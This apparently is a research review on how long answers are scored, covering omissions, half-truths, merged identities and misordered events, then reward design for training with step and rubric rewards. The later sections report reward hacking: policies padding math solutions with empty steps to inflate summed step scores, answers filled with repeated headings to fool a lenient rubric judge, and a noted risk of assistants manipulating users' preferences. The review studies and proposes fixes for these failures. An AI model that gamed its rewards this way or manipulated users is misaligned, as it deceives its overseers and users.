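Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, measured the effect of leaving out the most important fact. GPT-4o answered 6,733 questions from six datasets in a paragraph each. It then wrote two altered versions of each answer, one that omitted the most important piece of information and one that falsified it. For a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the version with the omission loses the opening sentence, which names the Apache, and begins with the remark that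 Geronimo was not a hereditary chief.

For questions with one right answer, the average scores in percent were:

| Score | Original | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Vital claims in the answer that the evidence supports | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Vital facts from the sources that the answer contains | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |

Removing the answer to the question barely changed FActScore, which went from 83.62 to 83.58 on open-ended requests such as biographies. The responses without the answer were also shorter, averaging about 17 claims instead of 22 on the single-answer questions, so F1@K with a large K would have fallen somewhat. Adding five or six other true claims would have offset that drop.

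For the second row of the table, a language model labelled each claim in the answer as vital, acceptable or less important, and the score used only the vital ones. This makes the score much more sensitive to a false key fact but no more sensitive to a missing one, because the model can only label claims that are in the answer. Only the score in the third row is strongly sensitive to the omission. It uses a list that a model compiled from source documents without access to the answer.

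Such a list is hard to get right. Even the untouched answers contained only about half of the vital facts, and 54% of them lacked at least one, compared with 68% of the answers with the key fact removed. So a missing item is weak evidence that an answer has left out something crucial. For biographies, it isn't clear what should be on the list. Wanner and colleagues note that nobody has settled whether a person's occupation matters more than their birthplace.

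A judge that reads a whole answer at once can still miss what has been left out. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made 500 flawed copies of accurate notes on medical consultations, removing a fact in 298 and adding or altering something in 202. A language model then read the full transcript of the consultation and a note, and judged the note as a whole, under eight combinations of instructions, answer format and number of attempts. Counting ties as half, it scored the flawed note below the original in 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, where chance would give 50%. A judge from a second model family had the same weakness.

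Listing the facts first helped detect omissions. A system that extracted the facts from the transcript and then looked for each one in the note flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the perfect ones. A single prompt with the same two steps flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively, while the best of the eight holistic designs flagged 8.3% and 6.5%. Most omissions still went undetected. Fox and colleagues use a judge of this general kind in production, and it was among those that did poorly on omissions. The main judges had to answer without extended reasoning, as is common when companies deploy them, so the results may understate what the models can do.

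These results complicate any simple case against splitting. Splitting the answer hides an omission, while splitting the source into a checklist can expose it.

Not every omission misleads, however, since a good short answer leaves out nearly everything. The harmful kind is the half-truth, an accurate statement that gives a false impression because of what it leaves out. *The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) gives the example of a politician who says that unemployment is at its lowest in fifty years and that this proves the government's policies are working. The figure is right, but the politician leaves out that most of the new jobs were part-time or gig work and that many discouraged workers had dropped out of the count.

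Their benchmark contains about 15,000 political claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact has rated. Each comes with evidence from PolitiFact's own article, minus the paragraphs that justify the verdict. On 2,000 claims from 2020 to 2025, one automatic checker, ProgramFC, recognized 6.9% of the half-truths. Another, HiSS, recognized 37.9%. Tang and colleagues then added a second look, which works in four steps:

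1. Sort the evidence into what the claim mentions and what it leaves out.
2. Infer the conclusion the claim invites.
3. List the assumptions behind that conclusion, and ask of each whether the conclusion would survive if it were false.
4. If omitted evidence bears on an assumption that matters, reconsider the verdict.

With this addition, HiSS recognized 66.8% of the half-truths, and its half-true verdicts were correct slightly more often than before (55.3% against 53.7%). The improvement is large, but these systems already had the missing context. A checker that retrieves evidence about what a claim states may never find the evidence the claim leaves out.

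The benchmark's labels also don't cleanly separate half-truths from falsehoods. It counts PolitiFact's "Half True" and "Mostly True" ratings as half-truths but "Mostly False" as false. *Introducing, Mostly False* (Selby, 2011), which announced that rating, defines it as covering claims that have "some element of truth" but ignore critical facts that would give a different impression. The benchmark may therefore count some of the clearest half-truths as plain falsehoods. The definition does show that human fact-checkers were marking down accurate statements for omissions long before automatic checkers tried to.

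Half-truths can also arise when nobody intends to deceive. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, had groups of language-model agents discuss 710 personal disputes from an online forum and 1,044 news issues. They broke the background of each case into short facts, then gave every agent some of these facts and an initial opinion. After each of three rounds of discussion, they recorded which facts the agents still mentioned. They then used GPT-5 to judge whether those facts alone would give someone a misleading picture of the case.

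After one round, the surviving facts misled in 31.0% of the disputes and 33.9% of the news issues. After three rounds, the figures were 64.5% and 58.4%, even when a fact counted as surviving if any agent still mentioned it. The agents had kept broad statements and lost specific ones. On a five-point scale of abstractness, GPT-5 rated the retained facts 2.73 and the lost ones 2.33. All the surviving facts came from the original background, so a claim checker given that background would pass them all.

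The verdict "misleading" is a model's judgment, and people also find related questions hard. When human annotators checked the study's labels for which facts were critical, the average match was 77%. Wan and colleagues provide more direct evidence that such judgments can be wrong. They took uncontroversial disputes that a single model judged correctly when it had all the facts, and ran them through group discussion. The group got 19.2% of them wrong.

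### Contradiction and merged identities

Some falsified answers in the test by Wanner and colleagues contradict themselves. In one, GPT-4o changed the first mention of Geronimo's tribe to the Sioux but left the rest of the sentence alone, so the answer places him in the Sioux tribe and, a few words later, in a band of the Chiricahua Apache. A claim checker has a fair chance of catching this, because "Geronimo belonged to the Sioux" is false by itself. But averaging over all the claims reduces the error's effect on the score. Across the falsified answers to single-answer questions, precision was around 60% over the first few claims and rose as later, true claims were added. The final FActScore was only six points below that of the originals.

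In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) asked the open model Llama-13b-chat for a biography of Dick Hanley and gave it passages retrieved from Wikipedia about two men of that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and a figure in American football who died in 1970. The model merged them into one man who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports every claim in the biography, on one page or the other, so the biography's FActScore is 100%, and averaging is not the reason the score misses the error.

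The paragraph doesn't strictly contradict itself, since someone could have been born in 1936 and died in 1970. Its claims conflict only if they are all about the same person, which a checker that looks up each claim separately never establishes. Each separate claim keeps the name "Dick Hanley", but the name can refer to different people in different claims.

Chiang and Lee repair the score by fixing the reference before checking anything. Their version, D-FActScore, first sorts the claims into groups. Two claims belong together if a reader with no other knowledge would take them to be about the same person. It then finds the one Wikipedia page that best fits each group and checks the group's claims against that page alone. If T is the total number of claims,

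D-FActScore = (claims supported by the page assigned to their group) / T.

Suppose a merged biography has ten claims, seven true of the swimmer and three true only of the other Hanley. FActScore gives it 10/10. D-FActScore puts all ten claims in one group, matches that group to the swimmer's page and gives 7/10. If the text had made clear that it was describing two men, D-FActScore would have made two groups, each with its own page, and given 10/10.

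To find out how common such mergers are, the authors collected 500 names that several people on Wikipedia share. Human annotators rated 100 biographies by each of three models, all from 2023:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 |

The correction reverses the order of the two weaker models. Llama copied more faithfully from the retrieved passages, which raised its FActScore, but it was worse at distinguishing people with the same name. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person. The test used names chosen to cause confusion, so the gaps would be smaller for ordinary requests. But the models were answering a normal question with normal search results, and nobody had trained or told them to mix people up.

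An automatic version, in which GPT-3.5 does the grouping, ranked the three models as the human annotators did but was more lenient, giving Llama 86.4 instead of 78.4. D-FActScore also handles only one kind of bad combination. The paper gives an example it would miss: a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are right, but "because" falsely links them. The paper leaves false causal links to future work.

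### True events in a misleading order

A text can suggest a false cause without using the word "because". *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. Telling the same events with the outing first suggests that it provoked the violence, which shifts the blame to Amy.

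The MontageLie benchmark takes its name from film editing, where rearranging real shots can create a new meaning. It contains 1,303 source texts with an average length of 4,200 words, about half of them transcripts of television series and the rest from works of literature. Each has an accurate summary of about 260 words. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events in chronological order, and a program shuffled them. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a new summary one event at a time, with instructions to treat each event as happening after the ones already written. The new summary reads smoothly but tells the events in the wrong order.

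The amount of shuffling sets the difficulty. An inversion is a pair of events in the wrong order relative to each other. A list of n events has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so

shuffle degree = number of inversions / (n(n − 1)/2).

The degree is 0 for the true order and 1 for its exact reverse. With five events there are ten pairs. The order 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 has one inversion and a degree of 0.1, while 5, 4, 3, 1, 2 has nine and a degree of 0.9. The benchmark has four levels:

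| Level | Shuffle degree |
|---|---|
| Easy | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| Medium | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Hard | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Extreme | 0.05 to 0.15 |

Less shuffling makes the lie harder to catch, because more of the true sequence remains. But the number of inversions measures how far the order has moved, not how much the meaning has changed. Swapping two neighbouring events can make a victim look like the culprit, and moving an unrelated scene across half the story may not affect the meaning.

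Human annotators examined 200 of the false summaries and found the core events intact in 98% to 100% of them, depending on the level, and the meaning changed in 96% to 100%.

Zheng and colleagues report results as AUC-ROC. On a scale of 0 to 100, this is the chance that a scorer gives a randomly chosen accurate summary a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 50. The averages over the four levels for methods that check a text piece by piece were:

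| Method | What it checks separately | AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Short claims | 50.45 |
| SummaC-ZS | Sentences | 51.62 |
| SummaC-Conv | Sentences | 55.85 |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 56.63 |

FActScore did no better than chance. The sentence-level methods did slightly better, and the authors suggest that their larger pieces help. But a method could also gain a few points by reacting to wording, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the lies while the accurate summaries came from existing datasets. This explanation fits the numbers at least as well. ROUGE, which only counts words and phrases shared with the source, averaged about 54. AlignScore also scored about the same on the easy lies (56.5) as on the extreme ones (56.3), although a method that noticed the order should do better on the easy ones.

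In this test, FActScore ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from July 2024, and the other language models were open ones with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Current models are far stronger. That matters a good deal for judges that read the whole text, the best of which reached 64.23 on average, but much less for FActScore. Even a perfect checker of isolated events would have an AUC-ROC of exactly 50, because it would pass every event in both the accurate summary and the lie. DoveScore, the remedy proposed in the same paper, adds a separate score for the order of events.

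### What a sentence says and what a reader infers

Amy's story misleads because readers expect a narrator to tell events in order. Implicature is the philosopher Paul Grice's term for what a speaker conveys without stating it. In his account, listeners assume that a speaker is trying to cooperate. They expect the speaker to give enough information but not too much, say only what he or she believes is true, keep to the point, and be clear and orderly. They then work out what the speaker must mean for the remark to meet those expectations.

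Grice noticed that a speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction. "Amy went out with John and Mike hit her, though not in that order" is odd but consistent. If the first half stated the order of events, the second half would contradict it. A checker that correctly judges whether the stated content is true can therefore still pass a sentence that implies the wrong order.

The same reasoning explains why the warfarin answer misleads. A user who asks whether they can take ibuprofen expects a cooperative reply to mention any serious danger. When the reply instead lists pain relief, easy availability and rare side effects, the user concludes that there is no serious danger and takes "Doctors sometimes allow it alongside warfarin" to mean yes. None of the five claims states these inferences, and they depend largely on the question, which FActScore's checker never receives.

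One of the five claims, "Most people who take it for a few days have no serious side effects", is also misleading in scope. It is true of people in general, but the user, who takes warfarin, reads it as covering people on warfarin. Rewriting a claim so that it can stand alone may not help. In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) point out that such rewriting resolves references like "it" and "he" but does not specify the population, the period or the quantifier (words like "most" and "some") that make a claim checkable.

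Some scoring schemes do count implied falsehoods. *DECOR* (2026), a rubric for auditing deception in language models, draws on Information Manipulation Theory, which treats deceptive messages as covert breaches of Grice's expectations for conversation. The rubric's violations include fabricated facts, technically true but incomplete accounts, and ambiguity, euphemism and reframing that obscure what something is.

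A scorer can also write out what a reader would infer and check it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *What's Left Unsaid?* for news previews, the headline and picture people see on social media before opening an article. A model first writes down what a reader would conclude from the preview alone, then from the full article. If the two conclusions differ substantially on what happened or what it means, the preview counts as misleading, even if its words are accurate.

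The resulting benchmark has 6,000 previews, half of them misleading. Li and colleagues removed doubtful cases by keeping only the previews on which two strong models agreed. The largest open model they tested, Qwen3-VL-235B, caught 76% of the misleading previews, and the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family caught 42%. The small model caught 88% after fine-tuning on pairs of contrasting interpretations, compared with 75% after training on the verdicts alone. Writing out the inference therefore helps even when the model already has the full article.

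A model that looks for implications can also flag harmless text. The version of the 8-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before answering caught 71% of the misleading previews, up from 42%, but cleared only 68% of the harmless ones, down from 95%. Used as a reward, such a scorer would penalize many honest answers for impressions few readers would form.

The method also needs a full account to compare against, such as the article behind a news preview or the transcript behind a clinical note. The warfarin question has no such source, so someone has to supply what a well-informed reader would conclude, which amounts to supplying the right answer. The result also depends on the reader, since the five reassuring sentences would not mislead a pharmacist. The reader can also be a language model. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*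 (2026) uses the term "narrative overfitting" for the unsupported conclusions that language models draw from feeds of true posts.

Even when a scorer correctly infers the conclusion an answer implies, averaging can hide that the conclusion is false. If the scorer adds "this user can safely take ibuprofen" to the misleading answer as a sixth claim and marks it false, the other five claims are still true, so the mean is about 0.83 even though the answer could put someone in hospital.

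## The case for adding up local scores and improving them

One response to these failures is to keep adding up local scores but improve the scorers and criteria that produce them. On this view, long answers are hard to judge by any method, and splitting them makes judging easier and training more efficient. If a bad answer scores well, either a local scorer was wrong or no criterion covered the fault, and both problems can be fixed without changing how the scores are combined.

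### Locating the error

A single reward for a whole answer creates a credit-assignment problem because it doesn't show which part of the answer earned or lost the reward. Suppose a ten-step solution goes wrong at step 7. An outcome reward of 0 makes all ten steps less likely, including the six good ones. Step labels mark the first six as correct and the seventh as wrong. Lightman and colleagues argue that this matters most on hard problems. Nearly every solution to a hard problem contains an error, so learning that another one failed provides little information.

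An experiment on toxic language isolates this effect. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained GPT-2 to continue prompts without insults or threats, using an automatic toxicity detector as the scorer. One version got a single reward for the finished text, and the other got a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in the toxicity score since the previous sentence. When these drops are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, so the total equals the single reward up to a constant and both schemes rank finished texts identically. Toxicity, measured on the worst of four samples, fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with the sentence rewards.

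That is good evidence for dense rewards, although the texts had at most 48 tokens, so each had only a few sentences to tell apart. The detector reread the whole text so far each time, so the result doesn't support rewards that ignore context.

Local feedback may also be easier to give. In a second experiment, on long answers to factual questions, Wu and colleagues asked annotators to mark specific errors in an answer and, separately, to choose the better of two answers overall. Both tasks took about six minutes per question, but annotators agreed more on the specific errors. A reward model trained to pick the more complete of two answers was right 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for one trained on the overall preferences and 50% for guessing. The completeness model was given the entire answer, though, so the improvement came from asking a narrower question, not from showing the model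 less text.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Rewarding steps can also avoid rewarding answers that are right by luck. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using grade-school word problems. Some models learned only from whether the final answer was right, while others imitated worked solutions or learned from human labels on steps. The paper measured both final-answer error and trace error, which is, among solutions with a correct final answer, the share with at least one wrong step. One such solution includes the claim that "there are 2 days in a day" but reaches the correct total of 12 face masks.

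For each problem, the models wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. The errors are in percent:

| Training | Chosen by | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforced on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitated worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Reinforced on final answers | Outcome model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
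| Imitated worked solutions | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Imitated, then reinforced on a PRM | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 |
| Imitated, then reinforced on an outcome model | Outcome model | 12.7 | 3.4 |

Training on final answers alone did almost as well on final answers but clearly worse on reasoning. However, the policy in the last row had the lowest trace error, even though its outcome model had no step labels and had learned only to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer. The outcome model's step-by-step predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Spotting a bad step is probably easier for a model than working out the answer. Uesato and colleagues caution that this result may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to correct answers. The trace errors are also noisy, since the 12.4 becomes 2.1 if both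 annotators had to see the mistake and 22.8 if one was enough.

They also argue that an assistant rewarded for a user's total satisfaction could gain by tampering with the user's preferences, nudging them towards ones that are easier to satisfy. If each action is rewarded only with its own rating, the higher ratings that follow a nudge don't add to the nudge's reward. But this protection depends on keeping the ratings separate, because a policy that maximizes their sum over a conversation gets credit for raising later ratings.

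About six months later, Lightman and colleagues found a much larger advantage for step labels on harder competition problems. Their process reward model (PRM) picked a correct solution from 1,860 candidates per problem for 78.2% of the 500 test problems. Their outcome model barely beat a majority vote, and the PRM's lead grew with the number of candidates. On recent exam questions in physics, chemistry and mathematics, the PRM scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

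The two models had learned from different data, so the team ran a controlled comparison in which the large PRM labelled the same solutions for smaller reward models, either step by step or as a whole. The smaller models trained on step labels did better at every quantity of data. For wrong solutions, the step labels stopped at the first mistake, so the only information they added to a whole-solution label was the position of that mistake. Lightman and colleagues attributed the near tie in the earlier study to scale, since Uesato and colleagues had step labels for only 1,560 solutions.

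None of these experiments trained a policy on the scores. Lightman and colleagues used their PRM only to select solutions, and when later work trained policies on summed PRM scores, training sometimes collapsed.

Human step labels have also proved too expensive to collect at scale. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the common substitute, which is to sample several continuations from a partial solution and label its last step with the share that reach the right answer. If six of eight succeed, the step gets 0.75. This makes the label depend on the final answer again, so a wrong step gets a high label if the model usually recovers from it. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a verifier that reads proofs in ordinary language. Better scorers are also needed. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving*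 (2025) cites a 2024 finding that PRMs generalized poorly beyond the two standard datasets they were built on, and did worse than language models prompted to criticize each step.

### Local scores for prose

To train a model on long answers, Wu and colleagues used three reward models and added their outputs with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. The first marked each part of a sentence for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, the second marked each sentence for factual errors, and the third rated the completeness of the whole answer. Annotators rated the resulting policy better than one trained on overall preferences on 30.5% of questions and worse on 24.5%, with the rest tied. The margin was modest, but the other policy had been trained on the same kind of judgment the annotators were making. Its answers had also become more irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent than they were before that training.

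Removing one scorer at a time shows what each contributed. Without the first, answers became about three quarters longer because the policy copied long passages from its sources. Without the second, it answered directly but made things up. Without the third, its answers were concise and factual but left out relevant information. These results fit the view's diagnosis that the policy develops whichever faults no scorer penalizes.

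Wu and colleagues ended by asking whether language models could give such feedback instead of people. In fact-checking, the automatic version of FActScore soon produced averages close to those of human annotators, which made it practical to train on claim scores. But an average can be accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel. A method that rewards individual claims depends on those verdicts.

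*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) did the same for checklists. In its main additive variant, a language model labels each criterion by importance, and the labels become weights: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls. Meeting one important and one optional criterion therefore makes up exactly for missing an essential one. In another variant, the judge sees the same rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10, so the paper already included an alternative to the sum. Most later work has kept the weighted sum and tried to write better criteria, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out.

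### Wrong verdicts

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on how much of the harm comes from scorers' mistakes. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science rubrics with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a much stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models that played no part in the training graded the same answers on the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the team counted the criteria for which the trained model had just started earning credit but which all three reference models rejected.

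With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The better local scorer also helped on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong judge kept improving.

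Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, start from the same problem but keep the cheap judge. In their medical run, the score from that judge, GPT-4o-mini, climbed to 72%, while the score from a stronger judge that cost twenty times as much peaked at 31.2% and then fell. Almost all of the cheap judge's errors were criteria it wrongly passed, and it wrongly failed at most 3.1%. Late in the science run, every answer reached the length limit, and the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

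Yang and colleagues' remedy is to hide a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step and compute the usual weighted fraction on the rest. They hide the same criteria for every answer to a question, so the answers remain comparable. Suppose an answer leads its group's average by 4 points and half the criteria are hidden. If the lead comes from one criterion worth 4, the measured lead is either 4 or 0, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. If it comes from four criteria worth 1 each, the mean is still 2 but the standard deviation is about 1. A trick that satisfies a single criterion therefore gives the policy a noisier signal than broad improvement does. They offer this explanation as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

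At 8 billion parameters, hiding half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Peak scores hardly changed, so the gain came from a slower decline. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 when no criteria were hidden. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria cover the same requirement, hiding each with probability 0.5 removes that requirement only one time in eight, while hiding them as a block removes it half the time. Hiding criteria in blocks did better in both domains and at every model size.

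Dropout doesn't make any verdict more accurate, so its success is stronger evidence that over-crediting does damage than that the proposed fix works. The stronger judge also graded against rubrics, so the experiment couldn't detect harm that the rubrics don't cover.

*FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify which of a checker's verdicts deserve trust. It splits a model's reasoning into facts, traces each fact to the tokens that state it, and has the checker give each fact a support score h between 0 and 1. It then deletes the most relevant sentence of evidence and has the checker score the fact again. If the score hardly changes, the verdict probably didn't rest on the evidence. In a pilot with human labels, all three checkers tested were right more often when their verdicts depended more on the evidence.

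Let A be the advantage of the whole answer, meaning how much better or worse it scored than other answers to the same question. Let r = 2h − 1, and let Δ be the change in r when the evidence sentence disappears. The tokens that state the fact receive

(1 − w)A + w r |A|, where w = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Δ − 0.16)/0.2)).

Suppose a poor answer with A = −1 contains a fact with h = 0.95. If deleting the evidence lowers h to 0.35, then w is about 0.99 and the fact's tokens receive +0.89, so training reinforces the fact even though the answer as a whole is poor. If h falls only to 0.90, w is about 0.43 and the tokens receive −0.19.

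On a 3-billion-parameter model, this raised the average over four factuality benchmarks from 23.2 with ordinary outcome rewards to 25.4. Removing either the token tracing or the reliability weights lowered the score by about a point. The gains are small, and the benchmarks don't test whether long answers repeat themselves. On the repetitive warfarin answer, the same rule could reinforce every well-supported paraphrase of claim 2, even if the answer scored badly overall for its repetition.

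### Missing criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues found that better verdicts were not enough. They compared answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge to answers from the untrained model. The three frontier models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

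The team attributes this to what the rubrics ask for. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something (a fact, a disclaimer, a format) carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the judge to verify correctness or confirm that something is absent carried 8.6%. During training, the share of the first kind that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. A rubric's writer can list the facts an answer should include, but can hardly list every way it could be bloated, tangential or subtly false.

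The team acknowledges that this evidence is correlational and lists reweighting and targeted negative criteria as experiments still to run. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes the diagnosis, arguing that changing the aggregation alone shifts the same reversal. Others have already tried to repair the criteria. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier method that adds a fixed set of criteria penalizing known failures, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defective rubrics before training, on the reasoning that fixes applied during training leave the defects in place.

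### Criteria that ask about relations

The standing objection is that no gain in accuracy will help a context-blind scorer tell the sound warfarin answer from the misleading one.

Defenders of the sum can reply that a criterion can cover more than one piece. "Makes each point only once" and "gives no advice that conflicts with its own warning" each get one verdict, and a weighted sum can include them like any other criteria. Wu and colleagues had already done something similar, since their scorer for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence took the whole answer as input before marking its parts. The scorer kept the policy from padding its answers, but annotators saw little or no reduction in those three kinds of error compared with the model before reinforcement learning.

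One difficulty is choosing the weights. Suppose each of the five claims in the sound warfarin answer earns one point, and a criterion against conflicting advice has weight w. The self-contradictory answer scores 5 / (5 + w), and a blank answer, which contradicts nothing, scores w / (5 + w). The contradiction could put the user in hospital, so the self-contradictory answer should score below the blank one, which requires w to be above 5. But that weight would penalize a contradiction about the price of paracetamol just as heavily. A narrower criterion, such as "never tells the user to go ahead with ibuprofen", avoids this problem, but only if its writer foresees that contradiction.

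Such criteria are also hard to judge. The simplest relational criterion requires two things together, such as a warning and the reason for it. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of error. In the largest group, 32.9% of the total, the judge had accepted one required element without the other. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors as the weak one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions.

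The reply shows that a sum of scores can penalize repetition and contradiction, but only if the pieces are no longer scored in isolation. A judge can't detect a conflict between two sentences unless it sees both.

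## The case for replacing the sum

Some researchers attribute the problem to summing the scores. They argue that the same step scores that help to choose among finished solutions become dangerous in training, because a policy can increase the sum by making its answer longer. Capping the total or counting only the worst step would remove that incentive without changing the scorer. Checklists that credit a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them follow similar reasoning, but the most direct evidence comes from process reward models (PRMs) in mathematics.

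### Empty steps that pay

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems. The model earned 5 points for a correct final answer, plus the PRM's score for each step, which was between 0 and 1. Six plausible steps could therefore earn more than a correct final answer.

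During training, the solutions grew longer and the number of steps rose sharply, until some steps were just a single word or an emoji. In the paper's example, the problem is to find the tenth term of a number sequence. The solution opens with steps such as "Find known numbers" and "Plug numbers into formula", which describe a method without carrying it out, and the PRM scores them between 0.93 and 0.98. It ends with steps such as "Step ready" and "Step nothing", which score 0.12 and 0.13. The total is 146.42, so the solution must have had more than 140 steps. Even the lowest-scoring steps raised the total, because their scores were still positive.

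The PRM's training labels probably contributed. Gao and colleagues labelled a step correct if at least one of eight continuations, written by a larger model, reached the right answer. An empty step after sound reasoning barely changes the larger model's chance of solving the problem, so the step usually counts as correct.

To confirm that padding alone could raise the reward, the team padded a correct solution in three ways. In the printed example, a problem about sharing 220 baseball cards, they added nonsense steps such as "Step done", repeated a middle step, or repeated the sentence that gives the answer. The summed PRM scores strongly favoured the first two kinds of padding over the original solution, even with a penalty subtracted for each step. With enough copies of the answer sentence, the third kind also beat the original under the step penalty and under a rule that divided each score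 by the number of steps.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two ways to bound the total. The first, Clip, chooses a threshold η and replaces each step score r with

min(r − η, 0).

Clip gives a step 0 if it scores above η, and otherwise gives it its score minus η. Eight scores are printed in the sequence example: 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93 at the start, and 0.20, 0.12 and 0.13 for the junk at the end. The plain sum is 4.78 for the first five steps and 5.23 for all eight, so the junk adds 0.45. With η = 0.9, Clip gives the first five steps 0 each and the last three −0.70, −0.78 and −0.77, so the junk lowers the total from 0 to −2.25. The total can't exceed 0, however many steps the policy writes.

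Clip doesn't penalize a repeated step that scores above the threshold. It also never rewards a new step, however useful, so the policy's only incentive to write a full solution is the separate reward for a correct final answer.

The other method, Delta, rewards the difference between one step's score and the next. In a solution with K steps, step k earns

- rₖ − rₖ₊₁ if k is less than K − 1,
- rₖ if k is K − 1,
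- 0 if k is K, because the reward for the final answer already covers the last step.

Suppose five steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.95, 0.6 and 0.7. Their rewards are 0.1, −0.15, 0.35, 0.6 and 0, which add up to 0.9, the score of the first step, because the intermediate scores cancel. If the policy repeats the third step ten times and each copy scores 0.95, the differences between copies are 0 and the total is still 0.9. Under a plain sum, the copies would add 9.5 to the total.

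Delta can train the later steps even though its total depends only on the first, because PPO credits each step only with the rewards from that step onwards. From step 3, these are 0.35 + 0.6 + 0 = 0.95, which is step 3's own score. Each step receives its own score plus the reward for the final answer, and nothing for later steps. Because the last step gets no PRM score, the model can still earn up to 1 point more by continuing than by finishing, but this advantage doesn't grow with the number of steps still to come.

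The table gives percent accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition-style problems. "Greedy" means the model always picks the most probable next token, and "sampled" means it picks at random according to its probabilities.

| Reward used in training | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Final answer only | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| Final answer + summed PRM scores, after one pass through the data | 11.2 | 14.7 |
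| Final answer + Clip | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| Final answer + Delta | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| Final answer + Clip and Delta | 31.4 | 28.2 |

Standardizing the PRM scores before adding them only delayed the damage. Greedy accuracy was 29.7% after two passes through the data and 12.4% after five.

Clip and Delta prevented the harm, but the PRM then contributed little. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, using both methods changed greedy accuracy by −0.4 to +0.9 points and raised sampled accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points, compared with rewarding final answers alone.

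### From the sum to the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, start from a mismatch. When developers use a PRM to choose among finished solutions, they often judge each one by its lowest step score. When they train a policy on the same PRM, they maximize the sum. A solution with a hundred safe steps and one serious mistake does badly in the first case and very well in the second. Cheng and colleagues therefore propose that training should maximize the expected value of

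min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ),

and they call the resulting method PURE.

Reinforcement learning also needs a return for each step, which is the reward the algorithm credits to the step when it decides whether to make it more likely. Let w be the position of the worst step. PURE defines the return of step t as

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and Gₜ = 0 if t > w.

Steps up to and including the worst one share its score, on the reasoning that the earlier steps led to it. Later steps get nothing because they don't affect the minimum.

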